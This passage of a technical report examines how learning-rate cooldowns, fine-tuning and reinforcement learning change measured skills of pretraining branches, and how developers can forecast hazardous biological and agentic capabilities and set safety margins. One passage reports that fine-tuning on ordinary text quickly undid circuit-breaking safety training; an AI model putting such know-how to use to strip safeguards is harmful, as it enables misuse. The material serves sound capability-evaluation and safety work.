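The averages also combine tests that gave different results. Without mid-training, the 8-billion-weight raw model scored 42.7 on MMLU after fine-tuning, and the copy cooled to zero in the last quarter scored 43.7. At 1 billion weights, the scores were 35.9 and 36.7. In these two settings, the raw models scored higher on instruction following and TruthfulQA, while the best cooled models kept slightly more of the knowledge that MMLU measures. But in the three other settings with 1 billion weights, the raw model also had the best MMLU score, by 0.3 to 0.6 points.

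### One test behind most of the gap

The 8-billion-weight models with mid-training show how much the choice of tests matters. The table compares scores after fine-tuning for the model that never cooled, one that cooled to zero during mid-training, as a curated branch would, and one that cooled to a tenth of the peak learning rate during pretraining and stayed there.

| Test | Never cooled | Cooled in mid-training | Cooled in pretraining |
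|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 64.1 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.4 | 44.8 | 43.9 |
| GSM8K | 54.7 | 34.5 | 47.3 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 36.4 | 32.6 | 29.9 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 40.2 | 40.0 | 36.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 31.2 | 30.9 | 29.0 |
| MMLU | 42.9 | 44.3 | 49.5 |
| Average | 44.7 | 42.2 | 43.7 |

Without GSM8K, the averages would be 43.0, 43.5 and 43.1, so the raw model's lead depends entirely on that test. Before fine-tuning, the raw model and the one cooled in mid-training had similar GSM8K scores, 52.8 and 53.9. After fine-tuning, the raw model's score was nearly unchanged, while the cooled model's fell by about 19 points. Part of that drop may be due to the prompt, which contained eight solved examples before fine-tuning and only one afterwards, but the prompt changed in the same way for the raw model.

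Yano and colleagues chose each fine-tuning learning rate by AlpacaEval score alone. A rate chosen for mathematics might have preserved more of the cooled model's mathematical skill, so the 20-point gap may overstate the difference between the two base models. The gap does show that a developer who tunes for one skill can badly misjudge another.

### Sharpness and forgetting

Fine-tuning can damage a model's earlier abilities because it moves weights that pretraining had already set. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, estimate the damage with the same quadratic formula that describes height above the valley floor:

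rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature in that direction

They call this rise forgetting. By their formula, the same fine-tuning step does twice as much damage to a model with twice the curvature. The formula usually overestimated the damage in their experiments, especially after long pretraining, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

A lower learning rate lets the weights enter narrower valleys, as the river-valley theory explains, so a cooled model should be more fragile. Yano and colleagues estimated that the total curvature of their 1-billion-weight models was two to three times as high in the cooled ones as in the raw ones. If the extra curvature lies in the directions in which fine-tuning moves the weights, then by the formula a raw model could move about 1.4 to 1.7 times as far as a cooled one for the same damage.

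Across the schedules, the sharper models scored lower after fine-tuning (correlation −0.71). This is suggestive, but with only seven models, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that other developers had released. It finds that the falling learning rate increases sharpness, measured by how much the predictions change when random noise is added to the weights. For SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, the paper also compares the internal representations of the base and fine-tuned versions at points along the pretraining run. The difference between them stayed constant until the learning rate began to fall, then surged. The same amount of fine-tuning therefore changes a cooled model more, but this measure doesn't distinguish useful learning from damage.

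### Marin's trouble with instructions

In 2025, Marin's developers cooled their 8-billion-weight model for the first time, lowering its learning rate from 0.0017 to 0.00017 over about 1 trillion tokens. The resulting base model was good, scoring 65.3 on MMLU against 66.4 for Llama 3.1, but it followed instructions very badly after fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning recipe worked well on Llama 3 and OLMo.

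The final learning rate of Marin's cooled model was high compared with other projects. OLMo 2's 7-billion-weight model peaked at 0.0003 and ended at 0.00003, and Marin's final rate was closer to that peak than to that end. Marin's developers also noticed that their model was less confident in its predictions and needed a lower sampling temperature, which makes its choice of words less random, to do well on AlpacaEval.

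They therefore cooled the model further, lowering the learning rate from 0.00017 to 0.000017 over about 100 billion tokens. According to the project's log, *898 Tootsie Soft-Raccoon*, the model then performed better on Tulu data during fine-tuning, but its AlpacaEval score rose only to about 4. The training loss fell for most of this cooldown, then crept up once the rate dropped below about 0.000022. Lowering the rate further made the increase worse, and neither removing weight decay (a constant pull of the weights towards zero) nor resetting the optimizer's state stopped it.

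*916 Tootsie Hypnotic Spoonbill* describes a second attempt, which stopped the cooldown at a learning rate of 0.00003 and added about 0.3% Tulu data and 1% FLAN data. The loss rose at about the same point as before, or slightly earlier. The team then tracked the size of each layer's weights and found that the weights of the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token, were growing out of control. Adding a z-loss, a small penalty on large output scores, fixed the problem.

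Marin used the penalty in its final cooldown, which lowered the learning rate from 0.0017 to 0.000017 over 1.34 trillion tokens. The fine-tuned model scored 18.3 on AlpacaEval, against 10.2 for the fine-tuned OLMo 2 and 34.9 for a version of Llama 3.1 trained with the Tulu recipe. But Marin had also changed its fine-tuning data by then, so the deeper cooldown doesn't account for all of the improvement. The rising loss also matters to testers, because a very deep cooldown can damage a branch in a way that looks like a limit of the checkpoint. The training loss of every branch therefore needs checking up to its last step.

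### The fine-tuning learning rate

The trouble with instructions also had a simpler remedy. Marin's *Experiment 950* reports that a much higher fine-tuning learning rate, along with some corrections to the chat format, solved many of the problems. The developers suspected that the model's weights had grown unusually large during its long training at a high learning rate.

In many layers of a language model, a normalisation step cancels the overall size of the weights, so only their direction matters. AdamW's steps are about as large as the learning rate, regardless of gradient size. A sideways step of 0.1 turns a set of weights of length 10 by about 0.6 degrees, but one of length 20 by only 0.3 degrees. A model with weights twice as large therefore needs roughly twice the learning rate to change its behaviour by the same amount. The pretraining loss doesn't show this difference because it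 doesn't depend on the weights' overall size.

To test this, Marin trained three models of 1.4 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens each and fine-tuned them with one fixed recipe. The final pretraining losses were very similar. The model that had spent the most time at a high rate had the largest weights and the lowest AlpacaEval scores:

| Pretraining schedule | Peak learning rate | Average AlpacaEval score | Standard deviation over four runs |
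|---|---|---|---|
| WSD | 0.001 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Cosine | 0.001 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Cosine | 0.0003 | 1.10 | 0.21 |

The gap between the first and last rows is larger than the noise between runs, but the gap between the first two may not be. All the scores are also very low, at about one win in a hundred comparisons. The report calls the first schedule linear in its setup description but WSD in its results. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) adds indirect support by finding that models pretrained with stronger weight decay adapt better to fine-tuning, including when the fine-tuning settings vary. Weight decay keeps the weights small, which should have the effect that Marin describes.

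Differences in fine-tuning rate and in the amount of cooling largely reconcile the two projects' results. Yano and colleagues searched for the best fine-tuning rate separately for each model. The 1-billion-weight raw model did best at 0.0003, while all six cooled models of that size did best at 0.0001. If the team had used 0.0001 throughout, the raw model would have done worse than it could, as Marin's model did under a recipe designed for other models. Marin's first cooled model also wasn't cooled very far. Its final rate of 0.00017 was more than half the constant rate used to train Yano and colleagues' raw models, so it was at a similar stage to those models.

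Fine-tuning can also remove some of the noise that a cooldown would. The fine-tuning rate that suited the raw model, 0.0003, was its peak pretraining rate, and the schedule lowered it to zero along a cosine, so the raw checkpoint went through something like a short cooldown on instruction data. A much lower starting rate would remove little of the noise. For the 8-billion-weight models with mid-training, the team's search gave a rate of 0.000001 for both the raw model and the one that cooled in mid-training, and the cooled model scored 4.5 points higher on AlpacaEval. That result resembles Marin's, but the raw model did better on GSM8K in the same comparison, which needs another explanation, possibly sharpness.

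Marin's experiments don't contradict the result of Yano and colleagues, because Marin never fine-tuned a raw checkpoint at the fine-tuning rate that suited it best. The experiments show that a model still at a high learning rate does badly under a fine-tuning recipe meant for models at lower rates. Weight size might also explain some of the measured sharpness, since doubling the weights in a normalised layer cuts the curvature to a quarter. But cooling over the last quarter of training reduced the sum of the learning rates by only about an eighth, which seems too little to change the curvature two- or threefold.

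### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning harder

More pretraining can also make a model worse after fine-tuning, even without a difference in schedule. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the training of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights, on instruction data. The base model improved steadily up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion-token one and about 2% lower on other tests, which put it level with a version trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. They named the effect catastrophic overtraining.

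The later checkpoints also had lower learning rates, because the schedule decreased throughout the run. To separate the two causes, the team trained models of 15 to 90 million weights from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, each with a cosine learning-rate schedule that ended at zero. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, and the resulting increase in loss grew steadily with the amount of pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Early on, the base model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so longer pretraining helps. Past some point, sensitivity grows faster, and the loss after fine-tuning starts to rise. Larger changes to the weights make that point come earlier.

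Overtraining appeared in OLMo-1B beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 tokens per weight. Springer and colleagues did not see it in the 7-billion-weight model up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per weight. If overtraining depends on the number of tokens per weight, larger models are less prone to it at the same token count, but the experiments don't establish that dependence.

Because of overtraining, fine-tuned scores may stop rising from one branch to the next while base scores continue to improve. A forecast fitted to the base model's loss would miss this. If a developer has seen a dangerous skill in one fine-tuned branch, a lower score from a later branch isn't reliable evidence that the skill has gone, because the later model may just need gentler fine-tuning.

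The length of the cooldown affects this sensitivity too. Watts and colleagues trained models of 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens with cooldowns of different lengths, then fine-tuned them on program code at many learning rates. A cooldown of 20% gave the lowest pretraining loss, but the shortest they tried, 5%, gave the best combination of learning the new task and retaining the old text. Higher peak learning rates also helped, even when they made the base model worse. A branch meant for fine-tuning may therefore work better with a shorter cooldown than a branch meant for measuring loss, and the shorter cooldown would also take less compute. But the models were very small, and all the cooldowns ended at a tenth of the peak rate.

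They also tried to keep the benefits of a cooldown while avoiding the sharpness. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves the weights slightly in a direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights, which steers training towards flatter regions. SAM roughly doubles the compute per step, so using it only during a cooldown that lasts 10% of the run adds only about 10% to the total.

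The team tested this by giving the finished 1-billion-weight OLMo-2 model 50 billion tokens of mid-training, with and without SAM. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version scored slightly lower, at 42.9 against 43.2. After fine-tuning on three of the four datasets, its average benchmark score had dropped 22% to 35% less than the other version's. The exception was a music dataset.

If the final cooldown will use ordinary AdamW, a branch meant to predict its result should not use SAM. SAM could still help in a branch meant to show how much a checkpoint can do.

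### Which problems will fine-tuning fix?

A base model's scores are also a poor guide to what post-training will add. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, compared 18 post-trained versions of two models with 1.5 billion weights. Other groups made most of these versions, using reinforcement learning. The study measured how much the success rate rose on each competition mathematics problem that the base model solved in fewer than about 10% of attempts.

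Different versions of the same base model improved on many of the same problems. By comparing one half of the versions with the other, Duan estimated that a perfect predictor would have a correlation of about 0.9 with the average gain. The base model's own success rate had a correlation of only 0.19 for one model and 0.29 for the other. The best single predictor available before post-training was the success rate of a larger model from the same family, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.45. For the first model, this predictor explains about 30% of the predictable variation, or (0.52 / 0.95)², where 0.95 is the ceiling for the problems in that comparison.

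One existing post-trained version was a better guide to a new one than any signal from the base model. A developer could likewise use an early fine-tuned branch to predict which problems later post-training is likely to fix. But the two base models' gains had a correlation of only 0.25, so the pattern is specific to each base model. Duan didn't compare a raw checkpoint with its own cooled copy, or an early checkpoint with a later one. Such pairs share far more training than the two models in the study, so their patterns should be more alike, but nobody has measured by how much.

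The final success rate was easier to predict than the gain. Signals available before fine-tuning captured 54% to 58% of the explainable variation in the final rate, compared with 24% to 30% for the gain. Testers may thus be able to forecast a fine-tuned model's total score reasonably well from the base model, even when they can't forecast which skills will improve. Forecasting which skills will improve matters more to a tester looking for one dangerous skill.

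### Fine-tuning both versions

A developer who wants to know the most a checkpoint can do should fine-tune both the raw checkpoint and the cooled model, and take the higher score on each test. In Yano and colleagues' experiments, the raw version scored about a point higher on average, but a cooled model had the best MMLU score in three of the six settings, by almost 7 points in one of them. Either version could therefore score higher on a test of hazardous knowledge. The raw version had the best GSM8K score in every setting that included that test, so it may also do better on other tests of multi-step reasoning.

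The raw and cooled checkpoints each need their own search for a fine-tuning learning rate, and the raw checkpoint's search should extend to rates at least three times as high. The developer should choose each rate based on the skill under test. At Marin's 5.4 billion tokens per fine-tuning run, trying eight learning rates for each of two models would take about 86 billion tokens, or 41% of one LLM-jp-4 cooldown.

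If the aim is instead to predict how the planned product will perform, and that product will go through a cooldown before fine-tuning, the cooled branch is the right starting point, even if the raw checkpoint scores higher. A developer with only enough compute to fine-tune one version can use the raw checkpoint for frequent checks, which saves the compute needed for a branch, as long as the fine-tuning learning rate starts high and falls to zero. A low score from that version is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill unless a cooled copy also fails the test.

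## Do cooled branches overstate or understate hazardous and agentic skills?

A cooled branch probably understates what a finished agent will be able to do, and by more than the cooldown adds to the branch's score. In one 2026 project, supervised fine-tuning raised a model's score on command-line tasks by 5.6 points, and reinforcement learning then raised it by another 14.6. The error is probably smaller for factual knowledge about dangerous subjects, and it can be in either direction, depending mostly on the text the model trains on after the branch point.

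No published study seems to score a raw checkpoint and its own cooled copy on biological, chemical, cyber or agentic tests, so the direction of the error has to be inferred from general benchmarks, experiments on later training stages, and arithmetic.

### The closest experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch to see whether removing certain biology texts from the training data would keep a model ignorant of dangerous material. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 four-choice questions. Experts wrote the questions to be harmless in themselves but to serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, on topics such as virology.

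The team trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text with a cosine learning-rate schedule. They then raised the learning rate again and lowered it to zero over another 50 billion tokens. They released checkpoints from before and after this last stage, so anyone could test both on WMDP-Bio.

The difference would still be weak evidence about the effect of cooling. By the end of the first stage, the learning rate had already fallen to 4% of its peak, so most of the noise that a cooldown removes was gone. The team also chose the data for the last stage partly to raise the WMDP-Bio score. Half of it was fresh web text, 30% academic text and encyclopedia articles, and 20% instructions and answers. A higher score after this stage would mostly come from the new data.

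A better test would start from an intermediate checkpoint, which the team released for most of its models. Halfway through the first stage, the learning rate was still about half its peak. A researcher could cool a copy from there on ordinary web text and compare it with a raw checkpoint at the same token count. Training on 550 billion tokens took the team about 15,600 GPU hours, so a cooldown of 50 billion tokens would take about 1,400, or 11 hours on their 128 GPUs.

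### Recall of facts

Cooling changes scores on everyday question answering only slightly. In experiments by Yano and colleagues, the average scores of raw and cooled models differed by one or two points. *Covenant-72B* (2026) compares a 72.7-billion-weight model immediately before and after its final annealing, which covered about 14 billion tokens, or 1.3% of the run.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
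| ARC, easy science questions | 81.2 | 80.9 |
| ARC, harder science questions | 56.4 | 56.8 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.4 | 44.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physical sense) | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 81.4 | 80.6 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.7 | 75.9 |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 62.5 | 67.1 |

Six of the seven scores changed by less than a point, while MMLU rose by 4.6 points, too much to be chance on a test of about 14,000 questions. MMLU is the closest of the seven to a test of hazardous knowledge, since both consist of specialised exam questions. The team also intended the annealing to prepare the model for post-training, so some of the gain may come from the annealing data.

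The toy experiment with cities and names suggested that cooling would barely improve factual recall. The six flat scores fit that expectation, but the rise in MMLU fits it less easily.

Cooling may also help most with facts that the model has learned only weakly. Suppose a model scores the right answer above its strongest rival by an average margin of 0.5, and noise in the weights makes that margin vary with a standard deviation of 1. The model then answers correctly 69% of the time, and cooling that reduces the noise to 0.8 raises this to 73%. With a margin of 2, the same change raises the success rate only from 98% to 99%, and with a margin of zero it has no effect. Specialised biology appears in few training documents, so it probably contains many weakly learned facts, and MMLU may therefore be a better guide to hazardous knowledge than the everyday tests.

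### Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge

Even if cooling raises a score on a test like WMDP-Bio, the model may not know more biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three other language models scored 50% to 55% without seeing the questions, and all three answered the same 405 correctly. The unfiltered model scored 73.3% on those 405 but only 43.2% on the remaining 868. A cooldown could raise the full-test score just by making a model better at spotting such patterns, so a developer comparing raw and cooled models should use those 868 questions.

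Guessing also makes real gains look smaller. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its score a on a four-option test is:

a = k + (1 − k) / 4, so k = (4a − 1) / 3

A score of 43.2% corresponds to knowing about 24% of the answers, and a 3-point gain in score corresponds to a 4-point gain in knowledge. The formula assumes that the model either knows the answer or has no idea, which is too simple for weakly held facts.

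Other choices change the score more than cooling probably does. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 43.0% when it was shown the four options, but 36.3% when it was shown only the question and they measured the probability it assigned to each answer. The two tests also use slightly different sets of questions. Their strictest filter lowered the scores to 35.4% and 24.4%, respectively. A difference of a few points between a raw and a cooled model means little unless both were tested with the same questions and prompts.

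Practice with the test format mattered less. Fine-tuning the models on about 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions raised their score on the harder WMDP-Bio questions by only about 2 points. These models had already seen many instruction examples in their last training stage, so a plain branch without those examples could gain more from the practice.

### Work with many steps

WMDP-Bio measures factual knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that causing biological harm may require other abilities, such as using tools and interpreting images. The eight-step mathematics example, which may explain the sharp rise in LLM-jp-4 scores that Liu and colleagues report, can be extended to tasks that need these abilities, because they also take many steps.

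Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right independently with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is then pⁿ. The table compares a raw checkpoint with p = 0.90 and a cooled copy with p = 0.93. Both numbers are assumptions, since nobody has measured the success rate per step before and after a cooldown.

| Steps in the task | Raw, p = 0.90 | Cooled, p = 0.93 | Cooled divided by raw |
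|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 93% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 59% | 70% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 12% | 23% | 1.9 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 2.7% | 5.2 |

The length of task that the model completes half the time rises from 6.6 steps to 9.6. Assuming that mistakes are independent and fatal probably exaggerates the effect, because agents can often notice an error and try again. If the model catches half its mistakes and gets one more attempt at the step, its success rate on the 20-step task rises from 32% to 47% after cooling. The gain in percentage points is similar to the gain without retries, but the ratio is smaller.

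Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of them have a success rate of 0.99 per step and the other half 0.81, which still averages 0.90. If cooling removes 30% of the errors in each half, as before, success on 20-step tasks rises only from 42% to 46%, because the model already completed most of the easy tasks and still fails almost all of the hard ones. A real test probably contains a mixture of such cases, so the gain from cooling could be anywhere from a few points to a doubling of the success rate.

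On long tasks, a raw checkpoint may score zero when its cooled copy would not. In the 50-step example, the raw model has an 81% chance of failing all 40 tasks, while the cooled model has a 34% chance. A developer can learn more by giving credit for each stage a model completes, because those scores start to rise long before the model can finish a whole task.

### Skills the model has not learned yet

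Cooling can't give a model skills that come from later training. For agents, the most important later stage is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how large the reinforcement-learning stage has become. Reflection pretrained Beam, which has 501 billion weights with 23 billion active for each token, in under four weeks on 6,144 processors. The main reinforcement-learning run then took four weeks on about 10,500 processors of the same type, so it used at least 1.7 times as much processor time. The model made over 100 million attempts at tasks, and its scores were still rising as the company added compute. According to Reflection, Beam developed its use of tools and web browsing during reinforcement learning, so a branch cut on the last day of pretraining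 would have missed those skills.

The branch's context window may also be too short for long tasks. Beam was pretrained on sequences of 16,384 tokens and extended to a million only in mid-training. LLM-jp-4 was extended from 4,096 to 65,536 in the same way. If each step of an agent's work adds 800 tokens to its record, a 20-step task just fits into 16,384 tokens, but only five steps fit into 4,096. An agent program can shorten the record by summarising earlier steps, but the test then measures the program's design as well as the model.

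### The same test before and after reinforcement learning

*SETA* (2026) reports scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, before and after reinforcement learning. The model's best run solved 3.6% of the tasks before reinforcement learning and 12% after. The paper calls Qwen3-8B the base model, but the version used appears to have already been post-trained. If so, the gap from a purely pretrained branch would be larger.

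*T1* (2026) reports similar work with a larger model, which has 122 billion weights and uses 10 billion for each token. Fine-tuning on example solutions added 5.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and reinforcement learning added another 14.6, raising the score from about 44% to 64%. After 70 iterations of one reinforcement-learning run, the model had gained 10.5 points in average reward on Terminal-Bench but only 1.9 on a companion test with longer tasks.

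The result of reinforcement learning also depends heavily on who does it. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes applying it directly to Qwen3-8B as well, and that model solved only 1.9% of Terminal-Bench 2.0. In *SETA*'s comparison, other models of the same size scored between 4.9% and 13.0% after various kinds of training. The highest score came from fine-tuning on over 254,000 recorded attempts by a stronger model, without reinforcement learning. The range from 1.9% to 13.0% is much wider than the likely effect of cooling on a score this low.

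Reinforcement learning may fail when the starting model almost never succeeds, because training has too few rewarded attempts to learn from. *OpenThoughts-Agent* attributes the failure of its direct attempt to Qwen3-8B's poor performance with the agent program it used. In the 50-step example, with 16 attempts per task, the raw checkpoint succeeds at least once on about 8% of tasks and the cooled copy on 35%. The cooled copy would have over four times as many tasks to learn from, so a small advantage in each step could grow during reinforcement learning.

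A better starting score doesn't guarantee a better final result, though. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, a model fine-tuned on less data ended ahead of a more heavily trained one. A raw checkpoint could likewise end ahead of a cooled model. Yano and colleagues found that raw checkpoints adapted slightly better to fine-tuning, but no one has reported whether this carries over to reinforcement learning.

### Can many attempts reveal what reinforcement learning will add?

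A developer could skip reinforcement learning and give the branch many attempts at each task, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. This would work if reinforcement learning mainly makes a model do reliably what it already does occasionally. Duan cites comparisons with large numbers of attempts that support this view for mathematics, but also studies in which prolonged training added new abilities.

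For agents, the evidence is less favourable to the shortcut of giving a cooled branch many attempts. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares models of two sizes on Terminal-Bench before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. This suggests that a cooled branch would still understate the finished agent, even with many attempts.

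The number of turns allowed in each attempt also affects the measured gain. On other tasks, the paper finds that the trained models' advantage shrinks when the limit is tight, and sometimes disappears or reverses. A developer who tests a branch with a short limit could wrongly conclude that reinforcement learning will add little, because the test stopped too early to show the benefit.

Part of the gain from post-training may also come from practice in the answer format, as it can with curated data. One of Duan's two starting models rarely solved 395 of the problems, and Duan set aside 146 of these because more than a quarter of the attempts at each had no final answer in the required form. A developer should check a branch's failed attempts for missing or badly formatted answers before deciding that it lacks a skill.

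### Correcting a branch's score

A developer can use an earlier pair of scores, from before and after reinforcement learning, to correct the score of a new branch. The calculation uses log-odds, as in the earlier forecast of test scores:

1. Convert the earlier model's two scores into log-odds and subtract the first from the second.
2. Convert the branch's score into log-odds and add that difference.
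3. Convert the result back into a percentage.

The *SETA* scores of 3.6% and 12% differ by 1.30 in log-odds, and the *T1* scores of about 44% and 64% differ by 0.82. Adding these differences to the log-odds of a branch that solves 10% of the tasks gives forecasts of 29% and 20%. Neither project started from a purely pretrained model, so even 29% may be too low for a purely pretrained branch.

The correction is more trustworthy if it comes from the developer's own previous model, tested with the same tasks, agent program and turn limit. It can also come from a smaller model. During development, Reflection periodically trained the next-largest model in a series with its latest recipe, partly to see how changes in pretraining affected the later stages. A developer who takes such a model through every stage can measure how much each one adds, though the gain may differ in the larger model, as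 it did with curated mathematics data in Meta's experiments.

Another option is to run a short round of reinforcement learning on the branch. This tests whether the checkpoint can learn the skill, but a poor result might only mean that the run was badly tuned, as the 1.9% and 12% results from the same starting model suggest.

### When a branch scores too high

Curated data in the cooldown can make a branch look more dangerous than the main run is. In *TheBioCollection*, Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2026) continued training a general model with 16 billion weights on 52.6 billion tokens of biology data, along with scientific papers and some web text. The model's score on their biology tasks more than doubled, with gains in every area, while its general language ability barely changed.

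The tasks cover ordinary research topics such as molecules, proteins and genes, so the result doesn't show a gain in hazardous skill, but it does show that a specialised skill can rise sharply without a visible change in general scores. If the developer never plans to train on such data, a branch that includes it overstates what the product can do. If the weights might be stolen or released, the branch is a useful estimate of what someone else could do with them. Contamination can also inflate a score, and a gain that comes from it doesn't reflect real skill in either case.

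Choosing the best of several branches adds a smaller error. Suppose five branches are equally good and each solves 23% of tasks on average. On a test of 100 tasks, luck moves each score by about 4 points in either direction, and the highest of the five scores will be about 5 points too high on average. The developer can remove this error by testing the chosen branch on fresh tasks.

Safety training can lower the finished model's score, because a model gets no credit for a harmful request it refuses. In Reflection's own tests, Beam declined or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. A base model has no such training and may attempt the task. In that case, the branch overstates what an ordinary user could get from the product, but it may still describe the underlying skill correctly.

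This distinction matters because some safety training is easy to undo. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. Models trained on filtered data still lacked the hazardous knowledge after the same fine-tuning, and they largely resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology papers related to the test.

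Filtering only the last stage of training might do much less. The team's filtered models all had filtering in both stages, so their results don't show whether a clean cooldown would make a model forget what it learned in an unfiltered main run. The team also found that filtered models could still answer the questions when a passage containing the answer was in the prompt. An agent that can search the web may therefore need little dangerous knowledge of its own.

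### Which errors are likely to be larger

The table gives rough sizes for each error. The figures come from different models and tests, so they can't be added together.

| Source of error | Effect on the branch's score | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning or reinforcement learning for agents | Too low | 8 points in *SETA*, 20 in *T1* |
| Short context | Too low | Total failure if the task doesn't fit |
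| Cooldown too short | Too low | 4 to 5 points on the 20-step task, if p reaches 0.92 instead of 0.93 |
| Cooled model adapts less well to fine-tuning | Too low | About 1 point on average, but 20 on one mathematics test |
| Curated data that the product won't use | Too high | Score more than doubled on biology tasks |
| Choosing the best of five branches | Too high | About 5 points on 100 tasks |
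| Later safety training or data filtering | Too high for the product | 8 to 12 points on WMDP-Bio, with filtering from the start |

For agentic skills, including cyber attacks that take many steps, the errors that make a score too low clearly matter more than those that make it too high. They are larger, and most are certain to occur because every pretraining branch lacks the later training stages. A plain branch's score is therefore best read as a lower bound on the finished agent's ability, apart from ordinary test noise.

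For factual knowledge, a plain branch should be close to the finished model if the later data is similar. It will probably understate that knowledge slightly if mid-training adds academic text, and overstate it slightly if later filtering or safety training has any lasting effect. Many real dangers combine knowledge with agentic skill. A model may know the facts needed for a task and still fail to plan and carry it out, so a developer should report knowledge and agentic tests separately.

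### How developers test for hazardous skills

Some developers already treat ordinary tests of a finished model as underestimating its dangerous capabilities. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes OpenAI's safety tests of two models whose weights it released. OpenAI fine-tuned versions of the larger model to be more dangerous, then ran them through the biological, chemical and cybersecurity tests from its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities.

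*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how, for biology, OpenAI trained an open model with reinforcement learning and taught it to browse the web while it reasoned. According to the paper, its comparison with other open models underestimates their worst-case abilities, because they didn't receive the same fine-tuning and tools. Testing a cooled branch without further training can underestimate its worst-case abilities for the same reason.

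Developers have also taken precautions without firm evidence that a model had reached a dangerous level. O'Brien and colleagues cite three examples from 2025. Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Google DeepMind wrote that revisions to a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the following months could reach the company's critical level for helping novices cause harm.

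A series of branches could support a forecast like Google DeepMind's. A branch can show during training that the developer will soon be unable to rule out a dangerous skill, but it can't establish that the finished model will be safe.

A danger level may also depend on what other models can do. Reflection rated Beam as a limited risk in biology, chemistry, cyber attacks and loss of control, a rating that means it didn't materially add to the threat from comparable open models. Under a rule like this, a developer would need to compare each branch with the strongest open models available at the time, using the same tools and fine-tuning for both.

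### Setting a margin

Missing a dangerous skill is usually worse than preparing safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, so a developer should act before the forecast score reaches the danger level. How early depends on how much worse a miss would be.

Let P be the probability that the finished model will be above the danger level. If the developer does nothing, the expected cost is P × M, where M is the cost of a miss. If the developer acts, the expected cost is (1 − P) × F, where F is the cost of a false alarm. Acting is cheaper when:

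P > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 19 times as costly as a false alarm, the developer should act once P exceeds 1/20, or 5%.

To turn this into a score, the developer needs a forecast and its uncertainty. Suppose the danger level is 40% on some agentic test and a branch scores 12%. Earlier models gained about 15 points between the branch and the finished agent, so the forecast is 27%. The uncertainty has three parts, each given as a standard deviation:

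- 4 points from the limited number of test tasks
- 6 points from differences in how much post-training adds
- 3.5 points from the training still to come

If these errors are independent, the total is √(4² + 6² + 3.5²), or about 8 points. If they are also normally distributed, the finished model has about a 5.2% chance of exceeding 40%.

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Act if P exceeds | Act if the forecast exceeds |
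|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 40% |
| 9 times | 10% | 30% |
| 19 times | 5% | 27% |
| 99 times | 1% | 21% |

The developer in the example should act if a miss is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The 15-point correction comes first and removes a known bias, and the margin then allows for the remaining uncertainty. Someone who compared the raw 12% score with the 27% limit would wrongly conclude that there was plenty of room.

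A developer can use different margins for different actions. Starting to build safeguards is fairly cheap, so it makes sense at a low probability. Pausing the main run is much more expensive and may require a higher probability. A sensible first response to an alarm is to spend more on testing, particularly on fine-tuning the branch for the skill that triggered it. In the example, halving the uncertainty about post-training would reduce the total from 8 points to about 6, while testing on unlimited tasks would reduce it only to 7.

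The normal curve is the weakest part of this calculation. Developers have few earlier models to compare, and one successful training method can add far more than the average, as the range of results for 8-billion-weight models shows. With only three or four past comparisons, it would be safer to assume the next model will gain at least as much as any earlier model did, and to add the margin to that.
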